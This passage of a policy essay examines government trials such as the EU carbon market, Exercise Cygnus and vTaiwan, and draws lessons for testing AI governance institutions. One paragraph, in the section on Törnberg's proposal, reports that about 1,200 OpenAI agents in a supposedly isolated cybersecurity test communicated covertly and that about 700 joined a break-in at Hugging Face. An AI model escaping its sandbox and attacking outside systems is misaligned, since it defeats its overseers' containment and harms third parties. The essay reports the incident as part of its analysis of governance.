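The European Union tried out its carbon market on a much larger scale. In such a market, the authorities limit total emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, and companies that pollute less can sell spare permits to those that pollute more. The first phase ran from January 2005 to December 2007 and covered more than 10,000 power stations and factories. It had full legal force and was limited mainly in time. The European Commission treated it as a period of learning by doing.

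The designers lacked reliable figures for how much each plant emitted. National governments proposed how many permits to give out, nearly all of them free, and each had an incentive to be generous to its own industry. By April 2006 a permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €30. Then the first verified figures showed that emissions in 2005 had been about 4% lower than the number of permits, and the price roughly halved within weeks. Because companies could not save surplus permits for the next phase, the price had fallen to a few cents by late 2007.

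Some of the surplus may have come from real cuts in pollution, which economists have had trouble separating from over-generous allocation. Electricity companies also raised their prices to reflect the market value of permits they had received for free, so for three years customers paid for a scheme that gave companies only a weak and erratic reason to pollute less.

But the trial produced the data the designers had lacked. For the phase that began in 2008, the Commission used the verified emissions to cut governments' proposed totals by about a tenth. It also let companies save permits for later phases. In 2013 the Union replaced the national totals with a single limit and made most power companies buy their permits at auction. It kept the basic system of trading, monitoring and fines throughout.

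The ban on saving first-phase permits for the second phase drove their price to almost nothing, but it also kept the surplus from carrying over. This time limit contained the damage, much as Popper hoped small experiments would.

A second surplus built up anyway when the recession of 2008 and 2009 cut industrial output, and by 2013 companies held about two billion spare permits. Lawmakers eventually created a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market, and it began operating in 2019. The first phase took place during economic growth, so it did not show what a deep recession would do.

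### States as laboratories

American reformers often justify local trials with a remark by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the court struck down an Oklahoma law that required ice companies to get a licence. Brandeis wrote in his dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

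Less than two months earlier, Wisconsin had passed the country's first unemployment insurance law, which Brandeis's daughter Elizabeth had helped to develop. To discourage layoffs, the law required each employer to build up its own reserve to pay the workers it laid off. Reformers in Ohio preferred one fund for all employers, because a company in trouble could soon empty its own reserve.

Wisconsin delayed collecting contributions under its law until 1934 and paid its first benefit in August 1936, a year after President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act of 1935. Congress therefore could not have learned from Wisconsin whether the reserves would survive a slump or whether employers would lay off fewer people. These dates don't fit well with the common description of Wisconsin's law as a successful experiment that Congress extended to the whole country.

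Congress did get people with relevant experience. Edwin Witte and Arthur Altmeyer, who led much of the work on the federal bill, had both worked in Wisconsin's labour administration, where they had seen what it took to get such a law past employers and set up an office to run it. The act put a payroll tax on employers nationwide but let them subtract most of what they paid into an approved state scheme, so a state could create a scheme without putting its employers at a disadvantage. By mid-1937 every state had one. Most chose a shared fund instead of Wisconsin's separate reserves, but they kept the related idea of charging employers more if they often laid people off.

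People learned more from state deposit insurance, which ran for much longer. Between 1908 and 1917, eight states, beginning with Oklahoma, set up funds, paid for by the banks, to repay depositors when a bank failed. Farm prices collapsed after the First World War, and rural banks failed in large numbers. By 1930 all eight schemes had stopped working, and many depositors had lost money they thought was safe.

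The funds shared several faults. The banks in each state depended on the same few crops, so they tended to fail together. Depositors who felt protected had little reason to avoid a reckless bank, and reckless banks paid no more into the funds than careful ones. Where membership was voluntary, sound banks could leave as the losses mounted, leaving fewer banks to cover them.

The American Bankers Association used this record to argue against federal insurance in 1933, and Roosevelt was also wary of it. Congress went ahead after thousands more banks had closed. It spread the risk over the whole country, which was the easiest improvement for a national scheme to make, and gave the insurer capital from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. It began with a temporary plan that covered only $2,500 per depositor. But it kept the flat premium, another fault of the earlier schemes, and federal insurers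 did not charge riskier banks more until 1993.

The states meant Wisconsin's law and the deposit schemes to last, so they weren't prototypes in the strict sense. Nobody had planned how to collect evidence or decided what result would count as failure. Brandeis was right that the rest of the country was fairly safe from Nebraska's deposit fund, though the state's own depositors were at risk. His argument assumes that the harm stays inside the state. If a state tries a weak safety regime for AI models and one of the models turns out to be dangerous, people everywhere may be using that model.

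### Exercise Cygnus

The British government held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. More than 900 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency bodies took part. They had to manage the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic, with hospitals overwhelmed and no vaccine yet available. Ministers attended mock meetings of the government's emergency committee.

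The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not good enough for a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 detailed lessons. Local officials doubted, for example, that care homes could cope if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to make room. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes in a month, many without a test for Covid-19.

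The public inquiry into the pandemic later heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. One reason was that officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government did not publish the exercise report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy, so for three and a half years few outsiders could ask what had happened to the recommendations.

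The government did use one product of the exercise, an emergency pandemic bill that officials drafted afterwards. It became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in a few days in March 2020. This fits a claim by Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, that crises seldom lead to new governance mechanisms and more often activate existing ones. A finished bill was easy to use, whereas acting on "care homes need more capacity" required money and several years of work.

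Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left gaps. Cygnus began after the disease had spread widely, so nobody practised mass testing, contact tracing or closing the borders. Earlier that year, health officials had discussed quarantine and contact tracing in Alice, a smaller exercise about a coronavirus outbreak, but the government's main plan continued to assume influenza.

Chatham House recommends exercises for AI emergencies so that decision-makers can build up "muscle memory". Cygnus suggests that governments lose this memory as people change jobs. Many of the ministers and officials who took part, including the prime minister and the health secretary, had moved on by 2020.

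### What separated the useful trials

| Case | What was tried | What it revealed | What people kept | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic network, 1984 to 2000 | Three global tests, with up to 60 countries | Four data centres often disagreed | One centre, most of the main stations, the software | Whether key states would ratify |
| Chemical weapons inspections, from the late 1980s | Practice visits by about ten inspectors | Hosts could protect secrets and still give access | Managed access | Large sites, and whether anyone would ask for an inspection |
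| EU carbon market, 2005 to 2007 | Full legal force, more than 10,000 plants | Governments had issued about 4% too many permits | Trading and monitoring, with tighter limits | A deep recession |
| Wisconsin unemployment insurance, 1932 | One state's law, with no benefits paid before 1936 | How to pass and administer such a law | Staff, and higher charges for frequent layoffs | Whether the reserves would work |
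| State deposit insurance, 1908 to 1930 | Eight state funds | Banks in one state fail together | Insurance, with a national fund and a cap | Little, but Congress ignored the flaw in flat premiums |
| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Three days, more than 900 people | Hospitals and care homes could not cope | A draft emergency law | Testing, tracing and border closures |

The clearest difference is whether someone had to make a decision soon after the results arrived. The Commission had to approve new national totals before 2008, and by then it had the verified emissions. Treaty negotiators in Geneva needed a network, and many members of the Group of Scientific Experts sat on the panel that advised them. After Cygnus, no decision depended on solving the care-home problem, so officials could put off the work each year without immediate consequences.

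The form of the results also mattered. A government that wanted more permits in 2008 had to dispute measured emissions from its own factories, whereas it is much easier to agree with a conclusion like "not good enough for a severe pandemic" and then forget it.

Repeating trials also helped. If the seismologists had stopped after 1984, they would have gone into the treaty negotiations with a flawed plan for several data centres. Instead, they had time to find the flaw, redesign the system and test the new design. Britain held no second exercise on the scale of Cygnus before Covid-19, so it had no similar test of whether anything had improved.

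The last column of the table contains two kinds of gap. Some were gaps in severity, such as the recession and the large inspection site, and better organisers could have covered at least part of these. Others concerned whether a government would ratify a treaty, accuse a rival or spend money on a threat that had not arrived. Trials predict such choices poorly because the officials taking part know their answers have no real consequences.

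A pattern in six cases is weak evidence, and this one has other possible explanations. An obvious one is money, since a trial with a rich and patient sponsor may do well whatever its design. The United States paid about $30 million a year for the seismic data centre, while the follow-up to Cygnus lost its staff to other work.

### Successes are easier to remember

Historians and advocates choose their precedents selectively. Weyl and colleagues look for lessons in what they call "previous successful institutional adjustments", including the Bretton Woods conference that set up the postwar financial system, the early internet and Taiwan's online consultations. They openly acknowledge the harm done by one of their examples, India's digital identity system. But a list of successes can't show whether the qualities they praise, such as ambition and cooperation across sectors, were also present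 in projects that failed. Advocates who cite Britain's sandbox for financial firms or China's policy experiments have the same problem if they leave out the trials that failed.

Historical accounts can greatly overstate how often trials are useful, because historians are more likely to write about the useful ones. Suppose that governments run 100 trials and ten prove useful. Historians describe eight of those ten and nine of the other 90. A reader who finds all 17 accounts will think that nearly half of trials are useful, when the true figure is one in ten.

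The six cases here were not a random sample either. Each is well known because a treaty, a major law or a disaster came afterwards. If a ministry tested a licensing board and then dropped it, probably nobody wrote a book about it. Another source of bias is that Ringdal and colleagues, Console and North and Stead all worked on the seismic tests they describe. They report many awkward details, but they are also likely to think their work mattered.

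One remedy is to study every case of a certain kind, as is possible with early American deposit insurance. Fourteen states tried to protect bank creditors between 1829 and 1917. The eight later schemes all failed. Of the six earlier ones, which mainly protected people who held banknotes, those in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa worked well. Banks in those three states were liable for one another's debts and had the power to supervise one another. Studying only these three schemes or only the later eight could lead someone to judge state insurance too favorably or too harshly. All fourteen together suggest that insurance works better when those who pay for failures can also prevent them.

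Selection bias does less damage to evidence about how a trial works. The four seismic centres agreed on 40% of events, and ten inspectors can fit on a plane that is too small for thirty. Both findings hold even if historians have forgotten other tests. People can use these cases to learn how to run a trial and what it is likely to miss, but not to estimate how often governments adopt the results.

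### The problem of speed

The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years to go from its first meeting to a treaty. It agreed on its second global test in 1987, ran it in 1991 and was still working on the evaluation in 1992. That pace would be too slow for AI if systems may begin to improve themselves within one or two years, as some researchers told Watney.

The seismologists also had an easier measurement task. Underground explosions shook the ground in much the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so their early findings stayed true. An AI testing body would be measuring models that change every few months, and some of them might behave differently because they were being tested.

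The tools of seismology did change quickly, though. Console contrasts the telex lines of the 1970s, which carried 80 bits per second, with the 3.1 megabytes a day that the group exchanged in 1991 and the 36 gigabytes a day of the present network, more than ten thousand times the 1991 volume. The group had not foreseen this growth, yet Ringdal and colleagues say the main design from its 1978 report became the basis of today's system. National stations still send data to an international centre, which analyses them and sends the results back to governments. This division of labour has lasted through several generations of equipment, which is some reason to hope that well-tested procedures for AI could remain useful as models change.

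Most of the twenty years was not spent on testing, either. The first global test lasted two months, and the main part of the second took 42 days. Cygnus took three days. The mistake in the carbon market became obvious sixteen months after trading began, as soon as officials published the first verified figures. Much of the delay in the seismic work came from building equipment, recruiting countries and reaching consensus on everything, as the group's rules required. One government working with three or four AI companies could move much faster, although it would learn less about whether other countries would cooperate.

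Some faults appear only in bad years, which a trial's organisers cannot make happen sooner. Oklahoma's deposit fund lasted about fifteen years, and most of the trouble came after farm prices fell. The carbon market's second surplus became apparent only with a recession. An AI oversight body could have similar weaknesses, such as a budget that shrinks after a few quiet years or inspectors who come to depend on the companies for their next jobs. A one-year trial would probably miss both. Its designers would have to simulate a bad year, as bank regulators do when they test whether a bank could survive a hypothetical crash.

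## Choosing a design and testing it cheaply first

A government that can afford three trials will have dozens of proposed institutions to choose from. Researchers have drawn up several overviews of which institutions are missing, but these differ, mainly because the researchers started with different questions.

### Three maps of missing institutions

The most systematic is the *AGI Institutions Grid* (Klingefjord, 2026), a chart of the institutions that Klingefjord and his colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute think need to exist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The chart's rows are scales of interaction, from two parties dealing with each other up to the whole world. Its columns are functions such as protocols, preferences, rights and incentives. The chart grew out of a one-day workshop in Paris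 in February 2026, where 25 researchers from fields ranging from legal theory to climate policy tested how far they agreed on what was needed and what would count as success.

A grid makes people look at combinations they might otherwise miss, such as the rights of two AI agents in a private deal. But a cell may be empty because nobody needs the institution, or because an ordinary contract already covers the case.

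Besides the accident investigation board, Watney proposes more expert staff for Congress, private auditors, and a reserve of engineers with security clearance who can move quickly between AI companies and public service. He also suggests a "frontier capabilities observatory", which would use huge amounts of computing power to find out how far testers can push the best models on dangerous tasks. That would give society more time to prepare before such abilities became cheap.

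Nearly everything on Watney's list gathers knowledge, supplies people or gives advice, and nothing on it could order a company to stop. Legal Priorities Project's *International AI Institutions* reviews proposals for international bodies and sorts them into seven models. These include enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and distributing the benefits of AI, and Watney's list has no body for any of those three. He presents the list only as a few examples, but a government that limited itself to them would never test the most powerful institutions, where a bad design would do the most harm.

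*Designing New Institutions* (Mulgan 2024) covers a much wider range of subjects, from decarbonisation to mental health. Mulgan thinks the United States and Britain have created no major public institutions for decades, partly because politicians distrusted government and few people know how to design one. His suggestions, such as energy transition funds and data guardians, are not much help in finding gaps in AI governance, but his discussion of the problems every new organisation meets is more useful. For example, the head office has to know what the branches are doing in its name, and the founders are often the wrong people to run the organisation once it has grown. He also warns that organisations, unlike living things, share no underlying code, so a lesson from one kind may not apply to another.

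### What to try first

None of these maps ranks institutions by how much a trial would teach. Four tests can help with that:

1. A trial could settle the main doubt about the design.
2. The trial would cost little compared with the harm a bad design could do.
3. People could undo whatever the trial did.
4. The full institution would take a long time to build.

The last test is there because a government has to find a body's faults in advance if recruiting the staff takes two years. If it could set up the body in a week, it might as well wait until it needed one.

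Watney's reserve of engineers does well on all four. The main doubt is whether the engineers would come when called. An organiser could sign up thirty of them from several companies, put them through security checks, and call them up without warning on an ordinary day. Counting how many were at work in a secure building three days later would settle much of the doubt. The trial would cost some salaries and annoy a few employers. It should start early because security checks can take months, and Watney points out that the United States has no quick way to clear the foreign-born researchers who make up much of the staff at leading AI companies. The trial would show how many people that rules out, but not whether companies would release their best engineers in a real emergency, when they would most want to keep them.

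The observatory is a harder case. Its value depends on whether the abilities that are very expensive to bring out of a model today predict what ordinary users will be able to do cheaply in a year or two. To check this, researchers could spend heavily on a model that is eighteen months old, record which tasks it managed, and see whether later models could do the same tasks at normal cost. But the observatory does badly on the third test, because if its staff discover an easy way to make a weapon, the discovery can't be undone. A first trial could use difficult but harmless tasks instead, although the results might not hold for the dangerous ones.

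An international body that enforces limits on AI would take the longest to build, and a bad one could do enormous damage. But it fails the first test, because the main doubt is whether the United States and China would let it punish them, and the practice inspections for chemical weapons suggest that a trial can't settle that. Two friendly governments could still answer, in a few weeks, the smaller question of whether inspectors could tell from electricity records and chip counts that a data centre was training a forbidden model.

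These tests favour weak institutions, because a body that only gives advice is nearly always cheap and easy to undo. A government that applied them mechanically would test its advisory bodies well but leave its enforcement body untested. It is safer to use them to decide which part of an institution to test first, and to decide separately which institutions the country needs.

### What the design must specify

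Mulgan names twelve dimensions that anyone designing an organisation should think about, from its purpose and people to how it will cope with threats to its existence. A trial needs something more concrete, so the table lists seven things to write down beforehand, with invented answers for the observatory.

| Item | Question | Possible answer for the observatory |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Who serves, and who picks them? | Twelve testers on two-year contracts, whom an appointed director hires |
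| Powers | What can it do without asking? | Test any model on sale, and request unreleased ones |
| Information | What can it see, and who sees its findings? | Companies' own test results; dangerous findings go to five named officials |
| Decision rule | How does it reach a conclusion? | Two teams must get the same result separately |
| Money | Who pays, and can they stop? | A fixed grant, with computing time bought in advance |
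| Appeal | Who can challenge it, and where? | A company has ten days to take a finding to an outside panel |
| Ending | When does it close, and what happens to its files? | After eighteen months; the panel decides which files to destroy |

A small trial can succeed with some of these left open, because everyone involved is keen and gets on well. Mulgan observes that enthusiasm and informal arrangements can work very well for short periods but rarely survive setbacks and crises. A trial that succeeds without an appeal procedure can therefore give the false impression that nobody needs one.

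The answers also affect one another. If only five officials may see the dangerous findings, the appeals panel can't see them, and a company could never effectively challenge the findings that matter most.

### Design contests

A contest is a cheap way to get many designs at once. In February 2024, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two non-profits concerned with new technology, held one in San Francisco. It brought together 61 people, including mentors and judges, for two days (Erkers, 2024, *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*).

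The participants first listed 36 goals for powerful AI and voted on which groups of goals were most pressing. Global governance and cooperation came first with 40 votes, ahead of safe development with 31 and human potential with 26. They then formed nine teams, each of which designed an institution, had others attack the idea, and built a prototype to illustrate it, such as an app, a survey or a draft policy. Six judges scored each entry from 1 to 100 on its likely impact, feasibility and prototype quality.

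The Flourishing Foundation, which planned to certify AI products that are good for people's wellbeing, won $10,000. Two runners-up got $5,000 each: the Global Deliberation Coordinator, which would convene a representative sample of the world's population to advise on major decisions, and an institute for exploring future scenarios. Three months later, Duettmann and Erkers (2024) reported in *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* that all three were being turned into real institutions.

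Nine designs for $20,000 in prizes is good value, but the scores are weak evidence of which would work. The judges could tell whether the Coordinator's plan was clear and sensible, but not whether a government would act on the advice of a thousand randomly chosen people. Three of the six judges came from the two host organisations. The teams also worked on different problems, from testing AI models to software for brain implants, so the judges had to compare designs with little in common.

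An organiser who already knew which institution was needed could set every team the same problem. Ten teams might each write a charter for the accident board, then try to make one another's charters fail by applying them to the visa incident. If eight of the ten failed at the same point, the organiser would have identified a hard problem as well as collected some designs.

### Exercises

People who know the work can then test the surviving designs in an exercise. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a four-hour exercise about an attack on an AI system with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It held a second that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such attacks. Unlike most of Exercise Cygnus, these exercises led to a concrete result, because the organisers used them to help finish a particular document.

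Most AI exercises have had a broader purpose. In 2024, the team behind Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies, reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. It found that races between players tended to make the situation less stable and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster. According to Duettmann and Erkers, the scenario institute from the hackathon planned similar work that would combine wargames, computer games and role-plays to study how people might respond to powerful AI.

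Games like these can show which problems an institution would have to deal with, but not whether a particular institution would help. To test that, the organisers would have to run the same scenario several times, with and without the institution, and with different people in the roles. They also need at least one player whose job is to defeat the institution, because an accident board, for example, will look better than it is if the person playing the company's lawyer is too cooperative.

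The organiser can also spoil the test by inventing a rule and moving on, which is a natural response when players reach a point the charter does not cover. It would be better to pause the game and write down the gap, since finding gaps is the main reason for the exercise.

### Simulations and Törnberg's proposal

A simulation can repeat a case hundreds of times, far more than a group of officials would agree to. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends simulating AI rules before adopting them, but only to see how companies might react. Companies adapt to rules, often by moving a risk somewhere less visible. A simulation can reveal such reactions but is too simplified to predict how large they will be.

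In older simulations, the programmer wrote the rules that each agent followed, so the agents could exploit only the loopholes the programmer had thought of. Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a charter and look for loopholes in it.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, wants to make a science of this. He begins with the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. Törnberg concludes that making each agent safe is not enough, because the rules under which agents interact shape what they do together.

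He proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules. The models, tasks and resources would be as similar as possible, so any large difference in the results would probably come from the rules. Nobody can do this with countries, which differ in wealth, history and much else besides their institutions. A researcher could also vary several rules at once to find out whether they help or hinder one another.

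Törnberg takes most of his examples from science, where AI agents have begun to write and review papers. He puts forward seven principles for designing their institutions:

1. **Reciprocity.** Those who use a shared service must contribute to it. In a journal, people who run agents would earn credits when their agents write adequate reviews and spend credits when they submit papers.
2. **Accountable authority.** Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and an independent appeal can overturn their decisions.
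3. **Separate functions.** Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound without also deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. **Independence.** Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and they record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
5. **Criticism and correction.** Publication is provisional, agents earn rewards for checking earlier work, and the journal links each correction to later papers that relied on the mistake.
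6. **Human direction.** People set the goals and the acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods.
7. **Learning.** Designers compare different rules, watch for unofficial habits among the agents, and revise the rules.

He draws these from research on human institutions, such as Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and says that nobody can assume they will work for AI. Several could easily backfire. For example, credits for reviewing may produce many lazy reviews, and editors who depend on their performance scores may become conformists.

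An experiment could test the first principle by making reviews compulsory in one population and voluntary in another. The researchers would give both groups papers with planted errors, count the errors each caught, and check whether agents had started trading favourable reviews. Törnberg wants to measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within its authorised aims, since a rule might improve one and damage the other. He concedes that no such experiment can show whether those aims are legitimate.

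So far only a small part of this programme exists. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a non-profit scientific journal that AI agents use directly through software. It has a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions and a public log of every decision. Each agent has a lasting operator who answers for it, and the journal records which model produced each contribution. MoltJournal puts the first five principles into practice but not the other two, human direction and learning, which govern who sets the aims and how the rules change.

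The comparison of matched populations is still only a proposal, and Törnberg reports no results from MoltJournal either. Running one journal under one set of rules can't show that the rules made it better. But the rules are already machine-readable, so someone could change one, run a second copy of the journal and compare the two.

Other researchers have begun to use matched designs. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) describes five pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The agents could set up centres of government, resign from running them, and join or leave the groups that the centres served. The two simulations in a pair started differently but followed the same rules afterwards, so the experiment tested the effect of starting conditions. Testing rival rules would require pairs that start the same way and follow different rules.

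### A fishery where AI agents make the laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran an experiment that did vary the rules. Five AI agents fish in the same lake for up to twelve rounds. The fish they leave double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100, the agents can catch 50 every round indefinitely. Each agent needs seven fish per round, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches fewer than seven has to use its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the game permanently.

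Rehm used three versions of the lake. In the first, capacity stays at 100 and there is plenty for everyone. In the second, it declines to 65, which allows a catch of 32.5, so the agents get by only if they save during the good rounds. In the harshest, it declines to 56, which allows a catch of 28, enough for exactly four agents.

In half of the runs, the agents could only fish and talk. In the other half, they could also propose laws written as short computer programs, for example to limit catches, share out money or expel a member. A checker tried each law on a copy of the game and showed the agents what it would do. They then voted, and a law that won a majority stayed in force. Rehm tested eight models, most of them small and cheap. Each model had five runs for every combination of lake and rules, making 40 runs per combination. A run was a success if the group lasted twelve rounds and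 nobody starved, even if the group expelled someone.

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for five | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough, with saving | 5% | 5% |
| Enough for four | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help in times of plenty but made almost no difference otherwise. Even the improvement in the first row is uncertain. In twelve of the 40 matched pairs, the run with laws succeeded and the run without them failed, while the reverse happened in three. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%.

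In the harshest lake, the agents proposed laws that might have saved the group but voted them down. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposals were to expel an agent that the checker named, and fewer than 2% of these passed. Rehm then put one such law to a vote many times, changing only small details. It passed 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and so the preview showed no victim. Letting voters read the whole program did not close the gap, although most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words.

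Rehm blames much of the failure on voting, but another of the experiments suggests that voting was only part of the problem. When a single agent could pass laws alone, every proposal to expel someone passed, yet the success rate in the harshest lake was still only 15%. It rose to 27.5% when the agents reasoned more before acting, and to the same figure when they started with 100 units in a shared treasury. The agents that reasoned more expelled someone in all eleven of their successful runs, while those with a treasury kept all five members in ten of their eleven.

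A trial in the first lake alone would have made lawmaking look successful. Like the first phase of the carbon market, it would have provided no evidence about how the institution works in hard times. The repeated votes suggest that a charter should specify what decision-makers see before they vote. This is easy to overlook when writing the item on information.

### From agents to people

Five people on a shrinking lake may not behave as the models did. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites SimBench, a benchmark that compared language models with human behaviour in twenty datasets. Even the strongest models matched it only modestly. Better models won't necessarily behave more like people, because they may make fewer of the mistakes that people make.

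In laboratory markets, for example, volunteers often bid the price of an asset far above what they know it is worth, and then the price crashes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues gave the same task to AI agents in a 2025 experiment, which *Artificial Institutions* (2026) cites. The agents mostly kept the price near the asset's real value. A regulator who tested a rule against bubbles on these agents might well conclude that the market did not need it.

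Agents, like people in a role-play, have nothing to lose, and their choices can depend heavily on the wording of their instructions. In Rehm's experiment, adding a single sentence could raise agents' approval of their own expulsion from 2.5% to 91%. Few people would change their minds so easily about something so serious. Törnberg points out that seemingly independent agents may share the same model and errors, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than one opinion.

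Some findings should still carry over to people. If the accident board receives sixty reports a week and can process forty, it will have a backlog whether people or agents wrote the reports. If two deadlines in the charter contradict each other, neither people nor agents can meet both. Simulations are more reliable for finding these problems of arithmetic and logic than for predicting courage, loyalty or resentment.

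Designers can use simulated people to narrow down the options, then test the remaining ones with real people. *AI For Institutions*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, suggests that tools such as DeepMind's Democratic AI could help design institutions, and DeepMind's project worked in roughly this way. The researchers recorded people playing an investment game and trained simulated players to imitate them. An AI system then searched for a way of dividing the profits that the simulated players would vote for. When the researchers offered the result to new human players, most preferred it to the alternatives. This test with real people makes the result believable, but it covered only a game with small sums of money.

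### Institutions for the agents themselves

The problem is much smaller when the institution will govern AI agents. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that teams of agents already share limited resources, such as computing power and public databases. Agents that are harmless individually can still use these up together. For a rule about sharing computing power, a simulation with agents closely resembles the real setting, provided the models and the stakes are similar.

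In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. This is different from a regulatory sandbox. Someone may build a sandbox economy on purpose, or it may emerge as people start using agents. It may also be more or less sealed off from the human economy.

A sealed market is safer to experiment with. Automated trading apparently helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, and Tomašev and colleagues fear that a crisis among AI agents could spread to the human economy in the same way. But they say a completely sealed market would be useless, because the agents could do nothing for anyone outside it. It would also be a poor test, for the reason Popper gave about the isolated village. An organiser could start with play money, then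 allow small real payments with a daily limit, and raise the limit only after the agents had spent some time trying to cheat.

Meanwhile, a much more open version is growing without such a plan. Ruan (2026) reports in *Governance by Design* that by March 2026 more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though only about 12% were active during the period studied. Some agents could already make payments on their own. A data breach had exposed 1.5 million agent access keys, and attackers had planted 1,184 malicious add-ons in a related library.

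Ruan checked this ecosystem against 64 functions that, according to a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, every lasting society needs, and found at most 19% of them. The exact figure means little, because Parsons had human societies in mind and some of his functions, such as kinship, may have no useful equivalent among software agents. Ruan argues more persuasively that new rules are easier to introduce while the agents' habits are still simple, so slow experiments delay rules until they are harder to introduce. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single company or government controls how open the agent economy becomes. An organiser can seal off an experiment, but the agents outside will keep trading under their existing rules.

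## Running trials in the open and with the public

Simulated people can narrow down a list of designs, but only real people can accept or reject an institution. In a trial with the public, the organisers usually recruit participants, inform them about the subject, let them deliberate or vote, turn the results into a decision, and publish the method and anything that went wrong. Organisers have become fairly good at collecting opinions, but have found it much harder to get anyone to act on them.

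### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

The most famous public trial is vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public about new laws. It grew out of a 2014 protest in which demonstrators who opposed a trade deal with China occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks. Weyl and colleagues credit g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, with helping to defuse the crisis. The volunteers went on to create vTaiwan, and in the summer of 2015 they used it on a dispute between Uber and the taxi companies.

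Three ministries had asked for the consultation, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, and reached everyone else through social media posts, some of them paid. For four weeks, people voted online on short statements about how to regulate Uber. The points of agreement set the agenda for a livestreamed two-hour public meeting. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, then took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. Proposals from the meeting went into a draft bill, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*, and the government eventually adopted new rules.

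The consultation probably had this effect because officials were involved. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind vTaiwan's voting software, reports that staff from any agency able to change the policy must take part. Taiwan later placed trained "participation officers" across its ministries. The new rules did not end the dispute, though. Uber suspended its service for two months in early 2017 after lawmakers sharply raised fines for unlicensed rides.

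It is unclear how many people took part. Bertelsmann Stiftung gives more than 4,500, while Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000. The published voting data suggest there were fewer active voters. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) estimates the two opinion groups at about 410 and 398 people, based on the statement that drew the most votes from each group. That method misses anyone who skipped the statement, so the true figure is higher, but many of the 4,500 probably voted only a few times. Organisers should report how many people opened the page, voted, and voted on most of the statements, so that later accounts don't just repeat the largest number.

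### How Polis finds agreement

vTaiwan collected the votes with Polis, an open-source program that many other governments have since used. A participant sees one short statement at a time and chooses to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which leaves little room for quarrels, but anyone can add a new one for others to vote on. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into groups. In the Uber consultation it produced two, which *Sorting a Public?* describes as roughly those for and those against legalising the service.

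The organisers then look for statements that every group supports. One measure, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the shares of each group that agree. Suppose one group has 700 people and another has 400. If all of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 75% of participants support it, but it scores 1.0 × 0.3, or 0.3. A statement that 75% of each group supports has nearly the same overall support but scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56.

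The measure protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, and Polis always sorts people into two to five groups, however they divide. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations, most of which ran for one to four weeks. Polis had reported two groups in about three-quarters of them. Polis builds each calculation on the previous one, so Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone. The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could check, though he does not claim that his numbers are better. If a newspaper reports that the public split into two camps, that division may partly reflect how the software calculates groups.

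The order of the statements also matters. For most of the time since 2018, Polis has favoured statements that people agree with when choosing what to show next. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted had 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected, other things being equal. The organisers also write the opening statements (the median was 23) and can remove statements that participants add. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse the complete votes after a conversation closes.

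Polis was meant to be used as one step in a longer process. *Conversation Networks* (2025) describes how vTaiwan uses discussions beforehand to produce better statements, and facilitated meetings afterwards to turn points of agreement into practical recommendations. Both groups may agree that "Uber drivers should have insurance", but an official would still need to know how much insurance to require and who should check.

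### Writing rules for AI models

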